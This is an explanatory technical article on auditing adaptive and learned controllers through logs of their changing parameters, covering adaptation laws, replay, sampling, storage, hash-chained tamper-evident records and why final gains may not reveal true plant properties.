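# Auditing learned controllers through logs of their internal parameters

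## Controllers that change themselves, and the record they leave

An adaptive controller is a control system that changes its own parameters while it runs. Engineers have built such controllers into aircraft autopilots, rockets and drones, and some programs that manage the training of neural networks work on the same principle. In most other controllers, engineers choose and test the parameters and then leave them fixed, so anyone who has the design also has the settings behind every action. But two identical adaptive controllers may respond differently to the same sensor reading a month after installation, and neither the design documents nor the source code shows which values each was using at a given moment. Engineers therefore record the values over time to catch trouble during a run and to find the cause of a failure afterwards. Outside reviewers can also use these records to check an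 operator's account of what happened.

### The feedback loop and the loop around it

In a home heating system, the room with its radiator is the plant, the control engineer's word for the thing under control. A thermometer measures the room's temperature. The controller compares this measurement with the target temperature and sends a command that sets how far the radiator valve opens. The simplest rule multiplies the difference by a fixed number, the gain. With a gain of 20 percentage points per degree, a target of 21 degrees and a room at 19, the valve opens to 40 percent. As the room warms, the difference shrinks and the valve closes again. The path from measurement to command and back is the feedback loop, and the difference between what the plant does and what it should do is the tracking error.

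Suppose the owner then insulates the walls and the room starts to overshoot. A second program compares each day's temperature curve with the curve the designer wanted, and lowers the gain from 20 to 15. The next time the room is at 19 degrees, the valve opens to 30 percent. The target, the reading and the formula are the same as before, but the command is different.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace this idea to the 1950s. A 1957 definition that they cite describes an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. A year later came the MIT rule, which placed an outer loop around an ordinary feedback loop and adjusted a parameter θ of the inner one:

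dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the difference between the plant's output and a reference output, ∂e/∂θ is the rate at which e changes as θ increases, and k sets the speed of adaptation. If the room is warmer than the reference, e is positive. A higher gain would make it warmer still, so ∂e/∂θ is also positive, and the minus sign lowers the gain. Any rule that updates a controller's parameters in this way is an adaptation law. The early motive was to control high-performance aircraft, which fly in such a wide range of conditions that constant gains may confine them to a small part of that range. A drawback soon appeared. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lags well behind the measurement of the error. The outer loop can therefore fail even when the inner loop would be stable with fixed parameters.

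A controller can vary its gains without being adaptive in this sense. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) distinguishes adaptive control from gain scheduling, the most common technique in aircraft at the time. Engineers work out a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and store them in a table, and the flight computer selects a set according to conditions such as airspeed and altitude. Unlike a controller that learns online, a gain-scheduled controller has a table that stays fixed in flight, so an auditor who has the table and the flight data can look up the gains in use at any moment.

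### What moves during use

The records an auditor needs depend on which control variables change while the system is on. A control variable is an internal quantity, such as a gain or a learning rate, that sets how the system acts or learns.

Many learned controllers, whose rule for choosing actions came from data, have trained parameters that never change. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 neural networks to fly 1,000 different simulated quadrotors (four-rotor drones), one network for each. They condensed these into one network with 2,084 parameters, or weights, and flew it with the same weights on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The navigation system in *VLN on the Fly* (2026) runs that network directly on a drone's flight controller, also without retraining it for the airframe. A version number is enough to identify every weight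 in such a system.

The version number is not enough to explain every action, though, because the network has a recurrent hidden layer that carries values from one time step to the next. In flight, these values come to reflect properties of the particular drone, such as its thrust-to-weight ratio. Eschmann and colleagues report that the policy adapts within milliseconds. Its behaviour therefore changes while the weights stay fixed, so explaining a motor command also requires the hidden values at that step.

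An adaptation law that adjusts a few gains is much easier to follow. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe the one that flew on NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket of the Artemis I mission, in November 2022. A conventional gain-scheduled controller computes the steering command, and the adaptive part multiplies that command by a number k. There is one such multiplier for each axis of rotation, which makes three adapting gains in all. If one leaves out the limits on k and simplifies a filter, the law for each axis reads:

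(1/c) · dk/dt = K<sub>e</sub>y<sub>e</sub> − K<sub>s</sub>y<sub>s</sub> − (k − 1)

The signal y<sub>e</sub> grows when the rocket departs from a reference model of how it should respond, and this pushes k up. The signal y<sub>s</sub> grows when the steering command contains fast oscillation, a sign of bending structure or sloshing fuel, and this pushes k down. The last term draws k back towards 1, where the adaptive part has no effect. The engineers fixed the constants K<sub>e</sub>, K<sub>s</sub> and c before launch. An early version of the design had a single adaptive gain with limits of 0.5 and 2.0, so adaptation could at most halve or double the controller's response.

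Designers can also let a neural network set the parameters of a simpler controller, often a PID controller, which has three gains: one for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far and one for its rate of change. The network may have thousands of weights, which stay frozen, while the three gains change as often as the designer allows. *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022) describes a similar design. One trained module compares recent commands with the sensor readings that followed and uses the discrepancy to estimate six numbers that represent the drone's build, its payload and outside disturbances. A second trained network takes those six numbers, together with 23 that describe the current state, and outputs four motor speeds. The six values are easy to log, but none has the plain meaning of a gain because they feed into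 a network rather than a formula.

The hardest case is a network whose weights keep changing in use. Every weight is a control variable, and so are the quantities that govern the learning, such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and the exploration probability (how often the system tries something other than its current best action). A network of RAPTOR's size would have 2,084 changing weights. An earlier adaptive quadrotor policy, which Eschmann and colleagues use for comparison, has 114,872 parameters. At 100 records per second and four bytes per value, a log of three gains takes up about 4 megabytes an hour, a log of 2,084 weights about 3 gigabytes, and a log of 114,872 weights about 165 gigabytes. The two larger logs are awkward to store on a small drone, but interpreting them is probably the bigger problem, since a single weight seldom means anything on its own.

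Regulators have so far drawn a coarser distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it is not possible to qualify each version of a learning AI, and assurance has to address the learning itself. This distinction is a reasonable way to sort products for approval, but it is less useful for deciding what to record. A frozen network that resets a PID controller's gains many times a second would seem to count as learned AI, yet those gains change over time, as the rocket's multipliers do.

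### Parameter traces and the audit problem

A parameter trace is the time-stamped record of one or more control variables over a run. For the heating system, it might list a gain of 20 from Monday morning and a gain of 15 from Thursday.

An ordinary log records a controller's inputs and outputs but not its gains. It would show 19 degrees and a 40 percent valve opening on Monday, then 19 degrees and 30 percent on Thursday. If the controller has only one gain, a reader can recover it by dividing the command by the error, unless the error is zero, in which case the command is zero whatever the gain. If a second gain acts on the outdoor temperature, each entry gives one equation with two unknowns, and combining entries does not help if the gains changed between them. A reader could not recover the thousands of changing weights in a network this way.

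A training-metrics dashboard plots results, such as the error on held-out data, as training goes on. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) presents software for steering a training run while it is under way. In its example, a researcher who is fine-tuning the language model BERT looks at the validation curve, lowers the learning rate from 3×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁵ and asks for an evaluation and a saved copy of the model. The training loop applies the requests at a designated point, and a journal stores each one with its source, its result and the state of training at the time. Here the training run is the plant and the learning rate is the control variable. A dashboard would show the curve bend, and many dashboards can also show that the learning rate changed just before. The journal records that change too, along with whether a person, a script or an AI agent requested it. However, the journal covers only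 requests, so it would not capture the updates of a controller that changes its gains continuously by formula.

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the operator can check, from evidence, what a system did and why. The explanation of why can be quite limited. *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (2026) deals with software that picks a set of items to show a user together. The software's audit trace includes the learned model's scores and the explicit settings of the selection rule, so a reader can attribute a given choice to one or the other and know which part to question. The trace does not explain how the model arrived at its scores.

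Adaptation makes even this modest kind of answer hard to give. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph on systems that choose their own settings, Kriuk (2026) asks "what setting produced this output?" An engineer can look this up in a fixed system's configuration file, but an adaptive system's settings change over time, and each update may overwrite the last. Engineers can't supply the value from memory either, because they didn't choose it. Kriuk concludes that an adaptive system must come with a record of its trajectory, a record of where each configuration came from, and the means to reproduce its behaviour when it is deployed again. Kriuk calls any framework without these incomplete, however well it performs. On this view, auditors must still be able to examine a configuration after the system has replaced it.

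The monograph argues for this in a few paragraphs, without an experiment, and does not specify how often or how finely to record the parameters. The central point needs no experiment, because an output depends on both the input and the parameters at that moment. If the system has since overwritten those parameters, the input and the design are not enough to determine the output. However, an operator who has kept every input, the starting values and the exact code can recompute the parameters by running the adaptation law again, a procedure known as replay. Kriuk omits this option when claiming that an operator cannot answer the question without logs of the adaptation. The operator therefore needs either the parameter trace or everything required to regenerate it, which is a slightly weaker requirement than the monograph's. For three gains, keeping the trace takes far fewer resources.

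The risk of drift strengthens the case for keeping a record. Kriuk lists drift from accumulated small adjustments among the risks of self-modification. When drift is slow, each update may look harmless, and only a record that covers a long stretch of the run shows the drift.

### Who reads the record

The same trace can serve monitoring, debugging and governance, and these differ in who reads it, when, and what they decide.

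Monitoring happens during the run, and the log is usually read by another program because a person would be too slow. The program compares current values with preset limits, then lets adaptation continue, freezes the parameters, or hands over to a fixed, tested fallback controller. Monitoring depends heavily on reading new entries without delay and makes little use of old ones.

VanZwieten and colleagues made this comparison for the Artemis I flight, though as a check afterward rather than a live alarm. They plotted the gain on each axis against an envelope from pre-flight simulations that was meant to enclose 99.865 percent of cases. The gains mostly stayed within 10 percent of 1. The exception was the yaw axis between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the boosters were burning out and the engineers expected uneven thrust to provoke a response. Even then, the gain remained well inside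 the envelope.

Debugging starts from something odd in a finished run. During core-stage flight on Artemis I, the roll gain and other roll measurements, such as the attitude error, were more active than simulations had predicted. The engineers' later analysis pointed to friction in the bearings on which the core-stage engines swivel. When they used models that included this friction, the simulated flight also showed greater roll activity. So the fault lay in the model of the plant, and the adaptation law had responded to a real effect. Engineers who read logs for debugging know the system and have weeks or months to decide what to repair: the plant, the model, the adaptation law or the limits on it.

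When logs are used for governance, their readers include people who did not build the system and may have reason to doubt those who did, such as regulators, accident investigators and customers' auditors. They read the logs before an approval or after an incident, possibly years later, to decide whether the system may operate, under what restrictions, and who answers for a failure. VanZwieten and colleagues, two of whom had published the adaptive controller's original design, conclude that it performed as intended. The gain histories in their paper let an outsider check that conclusion, at least in outline. Outside readers need an accurate log, some assurance that the operator has not edited it, and enough documentation of limits, units and code versions to interpret it without the operator's help.

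## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

To reconstruct an action, a reader needs a record of two calculations: the one that produced the command and the one that changed the parameters. Take the heating system on the Thursday when its gain fell from 20 to 15. Suppose the adaptation law had asked for 13, and the installer had set 15 as the lowest gain allowed. A full record of that moment might look like this:

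| Field | Entry | What a reader cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 06:00:00, step 4,321 | Whether the gain changed before or after the overshoot |
| Observation | Room 19 °C, target 21 °C | Whether the command suited the situation |
| Gain before the update | 20 | Whether anything besides the adaptation law changed the gain since the last entry |
| Gain after the update | 15 | Which gain produced the command |
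| Signal that drove the update | Wednesday's peak, 1.5 °C above the intended curve | Whether the law was at fault or the signal it received |
| Limits applied | Law computed 13, minimum is 15 | Whether the gain settled at 15 or the limit held it there |
| Command proposed | Valve 30% open | Whether the controller or a later safeguard chose the valve position |
| Command issued | Valve 30% open | What the plant received |
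| Code and model version | Controller 2.3, settings file 7 | Which formula turned the gain into a command |
| Random seed | None, the law draws no random numbers | Whether chance explains an odd choice |

Recording the gain both before and after each update exposes changes made between updates. The value after one update should equal the value before the next, so if Thursday's entry ends at 15 and Friday's begins at 20, something other than the adaptation law has changed the gain, perhaps a restart that restored the factory setting. With only one value per entry, a reader would probably attribute the change to the law. The record must also make clear which value the command used. If this controller had computed its command before updating its gain, the valve would have opened to 40 percent.

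Recording the driving signal matters most when several influences act on one parameter. On the Artemis I rocket, a fall in the gain from 1.05 to 1.02 could come from fast oscillation in the steering command or from the term that draws the gain back towards 1, and the gain history alone does not distinguish them. Limits cause a similar ambiguity. A heating gain that stays at 15 for a month may suit the room, or the adaptation law may have computed 13 every day and the lower limit held the gain at 15. In the second case, the controller can no longer adapt in the required direction.

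The proposed and issued commands are equal on this Thursday, but they would differ on a morning when the room is at 13 degrees, because the formula gives 120 percent and the valve can only open to 100. In more complex machines, several layers of software may alter a command on its way to the motors. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, stores each action both as the normalised numbers that a policy outputs and in physical units. It also stores the inputs and outputs of the controller that moves the robot's lower body. Recording both the original and the final version is also useful when a person overrides the system. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard record for automated decisions such as fraud checks. After an override, the record must contain the original output, the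 replacement and the time of the change. If the original decision came from an algorithm, the record must also include who intervened and why.

A parameter value can be useless without the version field. In *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability*, the software picks a set of items to show a user, blending two sets of scores with an adjustable weight. The released files from the simulated user sessions give the weight but do not record how the software scaled the scores before blending them. A weight of 0.75 has a different effect when both sets run from 0 to 1 than when one runs from 0 to 100. The authors therefore treat the weights in those sessions as labels and do not compare them across models. The files also list the noise level and sampling rate from the privacy settings but do not establish how the sampling worked, so the authors could not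 verify the privacy guarantee that those numbers would normally imply.

The last row of the table is blank for the heating system, but many learning systems use random numbers, for example to decide when to explore. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence. *GzDRL* (2026), a simulation tool for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), includes a test of the seed's effect. Five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced matching learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely, although the hardware and all other settings were the same. Engineers can also log the random numbers themselves. *Retriever* (2026), a software framework for robot manipulation, treats randomness as an input and accepts either seeds or the numbers drawn. Logging the numbers takes more space, but they remain usable if a later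 version of the code uses random numbers in a different order.

Controllers with memory, such as the RAPTOR drone network, need an additional field for their hidden values.

### Requested and applied values

People and programs can also request a new value for a parameter, and the value that takes effect may differ from the one requested. *Interactive Training 2*, the software for steering a neural network's training while it runs, handles such requests in stages. The training program first declares which settings may change, giving each one a name, a data type, functions that read and write its value, and optionally a permitted range. In the paper's sample code, the learning rate may lie between 0 and 0.01.

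A person, a script or an AI agent then submits a request, which includes the type of action, its arguments, its source, an identifier and a timestamp. The server returns the identifier immediately and queues the request until the training loop reaches a control point, a place between training steps where the developer has decided that changes are safe. The loop then handles the requests one at a time. It moves any number outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, calls the training program's own function to apply the request, and records success or failure. All accepted changes are in place before the next training step begins.

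A log should record both the setting an agent requests and the value that takes effect. Suppose an agent requests a learning rate of 0.05 and the software applies 0.01. If the log contained only the request, a replay would use a rate five times too high and go wrong from the next step. The recorded result should therefore include the applied value, rather than only "success". The request is also needed because it shows that the agent asked for a value far outside the allowed range, which matters in deciding whether to leave it in control. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which describes a method for testing language-model agents, similarly recommends recording both the requested settings and those actually sent to the provider when an agent uses a model over the internet.

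*Interactive Training 2* presents demonstrations on five training tasks. In the first round of each task, no agent intervened. Each later round trained a fresh model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 planning the settings and adjusting them during training.

| Task | Some of what the agent could change | Score without the agent | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews (loss, lower is better) | Learning rate, gradient clipping | 0.354 | 0.220 |
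| Sentiment analysis from mixed sources (F1 score, higher is better) | Weight of each source and class | 0.568 | 0.656 |
| Small language model, tuned by layer (loss) | 27 separate learning rates | 5.346 | 5.055 |
| Small language model, two optimisers (loss) | Learning rates, momentum | 4.797 | 4.429 |
| Countdown number puzzles (accuracy on the hardest level) | Difficulty, exploration, clipping | 0.032 | 0.232 |

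These scores are weak evidence of the agent's skill. Each compares a single reference round with the best of seven or ten later ones, so chance alone would probably produce some improvement, and the authors say that the scores are not controlled comparisons. The demonstrations do show that one request format can handle very different settings, and that a reader can trace a decision from one round to the next. For instance, after the fourth round with two optimisers, the agent noted that it had not yet tried changing the momentum. It lowered the momentum from 0.95 to 0.90 for the fifth round, which gave the best loss in the table. The journal shows the order of these events, but not whether the lower momentum caused the improvement.

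The released journals also omit the hardware, clock times and step-by-step measurements found in the live record, and each round's entry lists only the actions that succeeded. An outsider can follow the agent's 1,207 successful actions but cannot count the failed requests or check a rerun against step-by-step values.

### Sampling rates and clocks

A digital controller changes its parameters at definite moments, so a log with an entry for every update misses none of the changes. A slower log can misrepresent an oscillation, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a gain swings between 0.9 and 1.1 ten times a second. A log with one entry a second records the gain at the same point of the swing each time, so the gain appears constant. With nine entries a second, the gain appears to oscillate smoothly once a second. Avoiding this requires more than two entries for each cycle of the fastest oscillation,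 which here means more than 20 a second.

Averaging the values before logging them doesn't help, because the average of this gain stays at 1.0. If there isn't enough storage to log every update, the logger can still examine each one and store the lowest and highest values since its last entry. A reader would then see that the gain had ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, but not how often it swung.

Sensors, controllers and safety systems often run on separate computers, each with its own clock, so the timestamps in their logs may not line up. At 100 entries a second, a difference of 30 milliseconds shifts one log against another by three entries. Anyone who matches the logs by time will then pair each sensor reading with the wrong gain, and may see the gain respond before the disturbance that caused it. The error also grows, because a clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 milliseconds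 in an hour. Engineers can synchronise the clocks and log the remaining offset. The controller can also number its steps and include the number in every message, so that readers can match entries without relying on the clocks. Solozobov's record requires both a timestamp and a sequence number that only increases.

Clock times make it harder to compare a run with its replay, because they differ even when everything else is the same. *NetForge RL* (2026), a cyber-defence simulator, instead uses log timestamps that start from a point fixed by the seed and advance with the simulation, so two runs with the same seed give identical records. A controller on a real aircraft also needs to log real time, so that its log can be matched with radar or radio records, but its engineers can leave the clock field out of the comparison. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, made a similar correction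 to the records of some reinforcement-learning runs. At first, the fingerprint that identified each update was calculated partly from a counter and a label that had no effect on learning, so runs that had learned in exactly the same way appeared to differ.

### What exact replay requires

Replay tests a record by recomputing the action and comparing it with the one logged. The slate selection rule in *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* contains no randomness, so a replay can reproduce its selections exactly. For each set of items shown, the log must contain, or let a reader look up, the candidate items, the explicit settings, the target value, the user's state and the memory of items shown before. It must also include the learned scores before and after adjustment, the quantities used in the adjustment, the similarities between items, the final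 selection and the rule for breaking ties. The tie-breaking rule is easy to forget, but if two items tie for the last place and the code takes whichever comes first in memory, the replay may select the other one.

The *BiGym 2.0* recordings allow replay of the simulated plant as well as the controller. Each of the 1,200 demonstrations includes a snapshot of the simulator and of the controller's internal state at the moment the human operator took over. The developers ran the recorded actions of one demonstration from its snapshot 20 times, and the robot's joint angles at each step were identical in every run. Nobody can reset a real robot that precisely, so replay cannot reproduce its motion, though it can still recompute the commands from the recorded sensor readings.

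The recorded readings also stop being useful once the replayed system behaves differently from the original. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a stored list of answers is not enough if the agent asks new questions in the replay. Similarly, an engineer who replays a flight with one rule switched off needs a model of the aircraft to predict the new readings once the commands differ from those in the log.

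Even a complete record may not reproduce the original numbers exactly, because computers round. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, split long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. As *Retriever* notes, two live runs of the same program may therefore differ in their last digits. Developers can force a fixed order, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the relevant settings can slow training and may not cover every operation.

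If a controller has fixed parameters, a small difference between a replay and the original run usually stays small. But an adaptation law feeds the difference into the next parameter value, which affects every later update, so over thousands of updates the replay may diverge widely from the original. This weakens the case for relying on replay instead of a parameter trace.

If the operator has kept the parameter trace, a reader can check each update separately by applying the law to the recorded signal, starting from the recorded value before the update, and comparing the result with the recorded value after it. Rounding errors then do not accumulate from one update to the next. Each check still needs a small tolerance, and small deviations in the same direction can add up. At 100 updates a second, a tolerance of one millionth per update allows an unexplained drift of up to 0.36 an hour,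 so longer stretches are worth checking too.

The published tests give limited evidence of how often exact replay works in practice. Liu replayed more than 2.8 million recorded steps from two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, and every step matched exactly. All of these replays used one configuration of hardware and software. Liu did not test replay on different hardware, which an outside auditor would often need because the operator's machine may no longer exist.

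### Storage, and what the savings cost

Logging a controller's 20 adapting parameters as four-byte numbers 100 times a second produces 20 × 4 × 100 × 3,600 bytes, or 28.8 megabytes, an hour. The record's other fields may multiply this several times, but the log is still easy to store. A network with a million changing weights produces 1.44 terabytes an hour at the same rate.

Compression alone does not solve the problem. Gzip losslessly compressed one of Liu's traces from 61.3 to 12.3 megabytes. A similar fivefold reduction for the million weights would still leave 288 gigabytes an hour, and neural-network weights may compress less well than that trace.

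Saving all the weights occasionally and recomputing the values in between loses the least information. A checkpoint of a million weights takes 4 megabytes, so saving one a minute takes 240 megabytes an hour. If the controller is trained with Adam, a common method, each checkpoint must also include the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight, which brings the total to 720 megabytes an hour. The operator must also keep every input to the learning rule, which may take up far more space than the checkpoints. Each step of a *BiGym 2.0* demonstration includes three colour images of only 84 by 84 pixels, but at 100 steps a second these would come to about 23 gigabytes an hour before compression.

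The values between checkpoints are then only as reliable as the replay. Liu's records offer a partial check because they include a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. At 100 updates a second, these fingerprints would take about 23 megabytes an hour. A reader can check recomputed weights against a fingerprint but cannot recover the weights from it. A difference in the last digit of one weight changes the whole fingerprint, so this check works only when the replay is exact.

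Operators can instead store every change to the weights. This saves space if only a few weights change at each update, but very little if they all do.

Summaries of the parameters are much smaller than the parameters themselves. An operator might log the average size of the weights in each layer; one of the *Interactive Training 2* demonstrations logged a similar measure. Such a log can show that a layer's weights are growing out of control, but nobody can recompute an action from the log, because many different sets of weights have the same average.

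A summary log is more useful for the slate selector. To replay a choice of 10 items from 100 candidates exactly, the log needs several numbers for each candidate and up to 1,000 similarities. A smaller log keeps the margin by which each of the 10 chosen items beat its closest rival, a limit on how far changes in the learned scores could have moved the totals, and references to the inputs. If the smallest margin is 0.06 and no total moved by more than 0.02, the selection must be the same, because the gap between an item and its rival can shrink by at most 0.04. In general, the selection is unchanged if every total moved by less than half the smallest margin. If the movement was larger, the selection may have changed. The scores themselves cannot be recovered from the margins.

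Operators can also keep brief records most of the time and full ones when something unusual happens. Solozobov proposes three levels, with estimated sizes of 200–500 bytes, 2–5 kilobytes and 5–20 kilobytes per decision. At 100 decisions a second, the briefest level would produce at most 180 megabytes an hour and the fullest up to 7.2 gigabytes. Solozobov has not yet measured a working system. Each record includes its level, so an auditor can tell a deliberately brief entry from an incomplete one.

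Event-triggered capture can miss the cause of the event, which often lies in the seconds before the trigger. Keeping the most recent data in memory helps, although ten seconds of data on a million weights fills 4 gigabytes. The operator also has to guess what will count as unusual. A parameter that drifts slowly may never set off a trigger based on sudden change, so it makes sense to combine triggers with regular checkpoints.

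### Making later edits visible

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets out requirements for records that can serve as evidence. The paper deals with AI agents that act inside a company's computer systems. Its architecture has five components, called planes. One decides whether an action may go ahead, and the other four enforce the decision on the network, user identities, devices and data.

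Tallam distinguishes an audit record from an ordinary log, which developers write for their own use and which may be incomplete. Every audit record has the same structure and makes sense on its own. It gives the authority under which the agent acted, the system's decision, the rules that led to it, and whether each of the four enforcing components carried it out. It also links to related records, so that a reader can tell when one is missing. A missing record must look different from a period when nothing happened. A controller can meet the last requirement by writing an entry at every step, even when no parameter changed.

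Tallam also asks that a partial record still limit what the system could have done, and that the limits tighten as more of the record is recovered. This works well for parameters. Suppose a controller's gain was 1.00 when its log broke off for ten seconds, and the software allows the gain to change by at most 0.01 a second. During the gap, the gain must have stayed between 0.90 and 1.10. If the first entry after the gap shows 1.04, the range narrows to between 0.97 and 1.07, because the gain also had to reach 1.04 by the end of the gap. The calculation is valid only if nothing else, such as a restart, could change the gain.

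To expose alterations, Tallam requires a digital signature on every record and a chain that links the records together. The chain relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, the function in Liu's system, produces 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Each new hash covers the previous hash and the new entry together:

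h<sub>t</sub> = H(h<sub>t−1</sub> ∥ entry<sub>t</sub>)

Here H is the hash function and ∥ means that one piece of data follows the other. To check the log, an auditor starts with the first entry, computes each hash in turn and compares it with the stored one. If the operator of the heating system later changes Thursday's gain from 15 to 18, the hash of Thursday's entry no longer matches, so the auditor knows to examine that entry.

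An operator who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every hash from Thursday onwards, which takes a computer very little time and makes the chain consistent again. Signatures do not prevent this if the operator holds the signing key. The operator therefore has to lodge the latest hash at regular intervals with someone outside its control, such as a regulator or a customer. If the operator then rewrites the chain, the new hash will not match the one lodged. The outside party stores only 32 bytes each time and never sees the log. The operator can still change entries made since the last lodging. If it lodges a hash every hour on the hour and something goes wrong at 10:20, it has 40 minutes to rewrite the record before the next hash is due.

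Two small tests illustrate the difference that lodging a log's latest hash outside makes. Liu changed one value in the first entry of a copied log of 100,000 decisions without recomputing the hashes, and the checking program rejected the copy at the first step, which confirms that the check works against a careless edit. Tallam deleted one record at random from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone exposed 88.2 percent of the deletions, and the chain with regular outside confirmation of its latest hash exposed all of them. The chain alone failed when the deleted record was the last one, because no later record refers to it, so the failure rate implies logs of only eight or nine records. In a log of a million, a random deletion would almost never hit the last record, but someone trying to hide a crash would remove everything from the crash onwards, and the chain alone would not reveal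 it.

The chain also affects how operators correct and delete records. Tallam and Solozobov both rule out changing a finished record, so a correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one. When the operator deletes old entries after the legally required period, it must keep enough of the hashes to link the remaining entries to those lodged earlier. Otherwise nobody can check the chain across the gap.

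Liu states that neither the hash chain nor the replay can establish that the recorder recorded the run faithfully. If the recorder writes 15 while the controller is using 18, the hashes will still match. They will also match if the recorder leaves out an entry and numbers the rest without a gap.

A false entry can still conflict with records kept elsewhere. With the room at 19 degrees and the target at 21, a gain of 18 opens the valve to 36 percent, but the false entry records a gain of 15 and an opening of 30 percent. If the valve keeps its own log, the operator has to falsify that log too, and any other record that depends on the valve's position, such as the boiler's fuel consumption. This is much harder when another company holds some of those records.

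## What the recorded values reveal about the system

A complete, unaltered log records every setting the controller used, but those settings are not measurements of the plant. An adaptation law only reduces the tracking error, and many different gains can bring that error to zero. The gain may therefore rise even when the plant has not become harder to control, and it may settle at a value other than the right one.

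### Why the error can vanish while the gain is wrong

The simplest case has one state and one adapting gain. Let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical reactor is above its working temperature. A hotter reaction releases more heat, so a deviation grows unless the controller acts:

x′ = ax + u

The prime denotes the rate of change per second, u is the heating or cooling command, and a is a constant that the designers do not know. They do know how they would like the reactor to respond, and they write this down as a reference model:

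x<sub>m</sub>′ = −a<sub>m</sub>x<sub>m</sub> + r

Here r is the operator's instruction, and a<sub>m</sub> is a positive number that sets how fast a deviation should die away. The controller's command is u = −kx + r, where k is the gain. With this command the plant becomes x′ = (a − k)x + r, which is identical to the reference model if k = a + a<sub>m</sub>. This value is the matching gain, k*. Since nobody knows a, nobody knows k* either, and the controller adjusts k by the law

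k′ = γex

where e = x − x<sub>m</sub> is the tracking error and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Subtracting the model from the plant gives e′ = −a<sub>m</sub>e − (k − k*)x.

To prove that the error disappears, engineers combine it with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The rate of change of V is

V′ = ee′ + (k − k*)k′/γ = −a<sub>m</sub>e² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex = −a<sub>m</sub>e²

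This particular law was chosen because it makes the two terms that contain the gain error cancel. V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases, so neither e nor k can grow without limit. V also cannot fall below zero, so e² adds up to a finite total over the whole run. If r is bounded, e changes at a limited rate and must go to zero for that total to stay finite.

The argument does not prove that k converges to k*. V′ depends on the tracking error e but not on the gain error k − k*, so V stops falling once e is zero, however large the gain error still is. The proof guarantees only that k stays within √(2γV(0)) of k*, where V(0) is the starting value of V. It also offers no way to check the gain during a run, because V contains the unknown k*. The Lyapunov-like monitors in some controllers therefore have to use other quantities.

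Richards (2023), in *System identification and adaptive control*, derives the same result for a wider class of systems and says the learning happens on a "need-to-know" basis. Control engineers generally accept this. *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws* (2025) treats parameter convergence as desirable but secondary, and Annaswamy and Fradkov consider it an advantage that safe control need not wait for accurate learning. However, it makes the gain less useful to an auditor who wants to learn about the plant.

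### The same plant with two final gains

Take the case in which the reactor should simply stay at its working temperature, so r = 0 and x<sub>m</sub> = 0. Let a, a<sub>m</sub> and γ all equal 1, and let the gain start at 0. The matching gain is 2, and the equations become

x′ = (1 − k)x and k′ = x²

As the system runs, x² + (k − 1)² keeps its starting value, because its rate of change is 2(1 − k)x² + 2(k − 1)x² = 0. The temperature and the gain therefore move along a circle until x reaches zero, and the gain settles at

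k = 1 + √(1 + x(0)²)

If the reactor starts 1 degree too hot, the gain settles at 1 + √2, or 2.41. If it starts 3 degrees too hot, the gain settles at 1 + √10, or 4.16. The temperature returns to its target both times. An auditor who assumed the controller had found the matching gain would subtract a<sub>m</sub> and conclude that a was 1.41 in one run and 3.16 in the other, although it was 1 in both.

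Since k′ = x², this gain is a running total of squared deviations, and it reflects past disturbances more than the reactor itself. It reaches 4 after eight separate disturbances of 1 degree, each with time to die away. The final gain does give an upper bound on the reactor's a, because the temperature could not have returned to its target if the gain had ended below a. In the first run, that bound is 2.41.

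The ordinary input and output log is enough to calculate a exactly. At the start of the first run, the reactor was 1 degree too hot, the command was zero and the temperature was rising by 1 degree a second. Putting these values into x′ = ax + u gives a = 1. The adaptation law does not include this calculation, so its gain does not reflect the result.

### Persistent excitation and its cost

Adaptation stopped in both runs because x went to zero. For the gain to reach its matching value, the signals that drive the law must keep varying. Let φ be the list of signals that the adapting parameters multiply. Annaswamy and Fradkov define φ as persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every time t after the start,

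∫<sub>t</sub><sup>t+T</sup> φ(τ)φ(τ)<sup>T</sup> dτ ≥ αI

The raised T next to φ(τ) turns the column of signals into a row, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that any combination of parameter errors must noticeably affect the command within every window of T seconds. With a single gain, it requires x² to add up to at least α in each window. In the first reactor run, x² adds up to only 2.41 over all time, so it adds up to almost zero in late windows and the condition fails.

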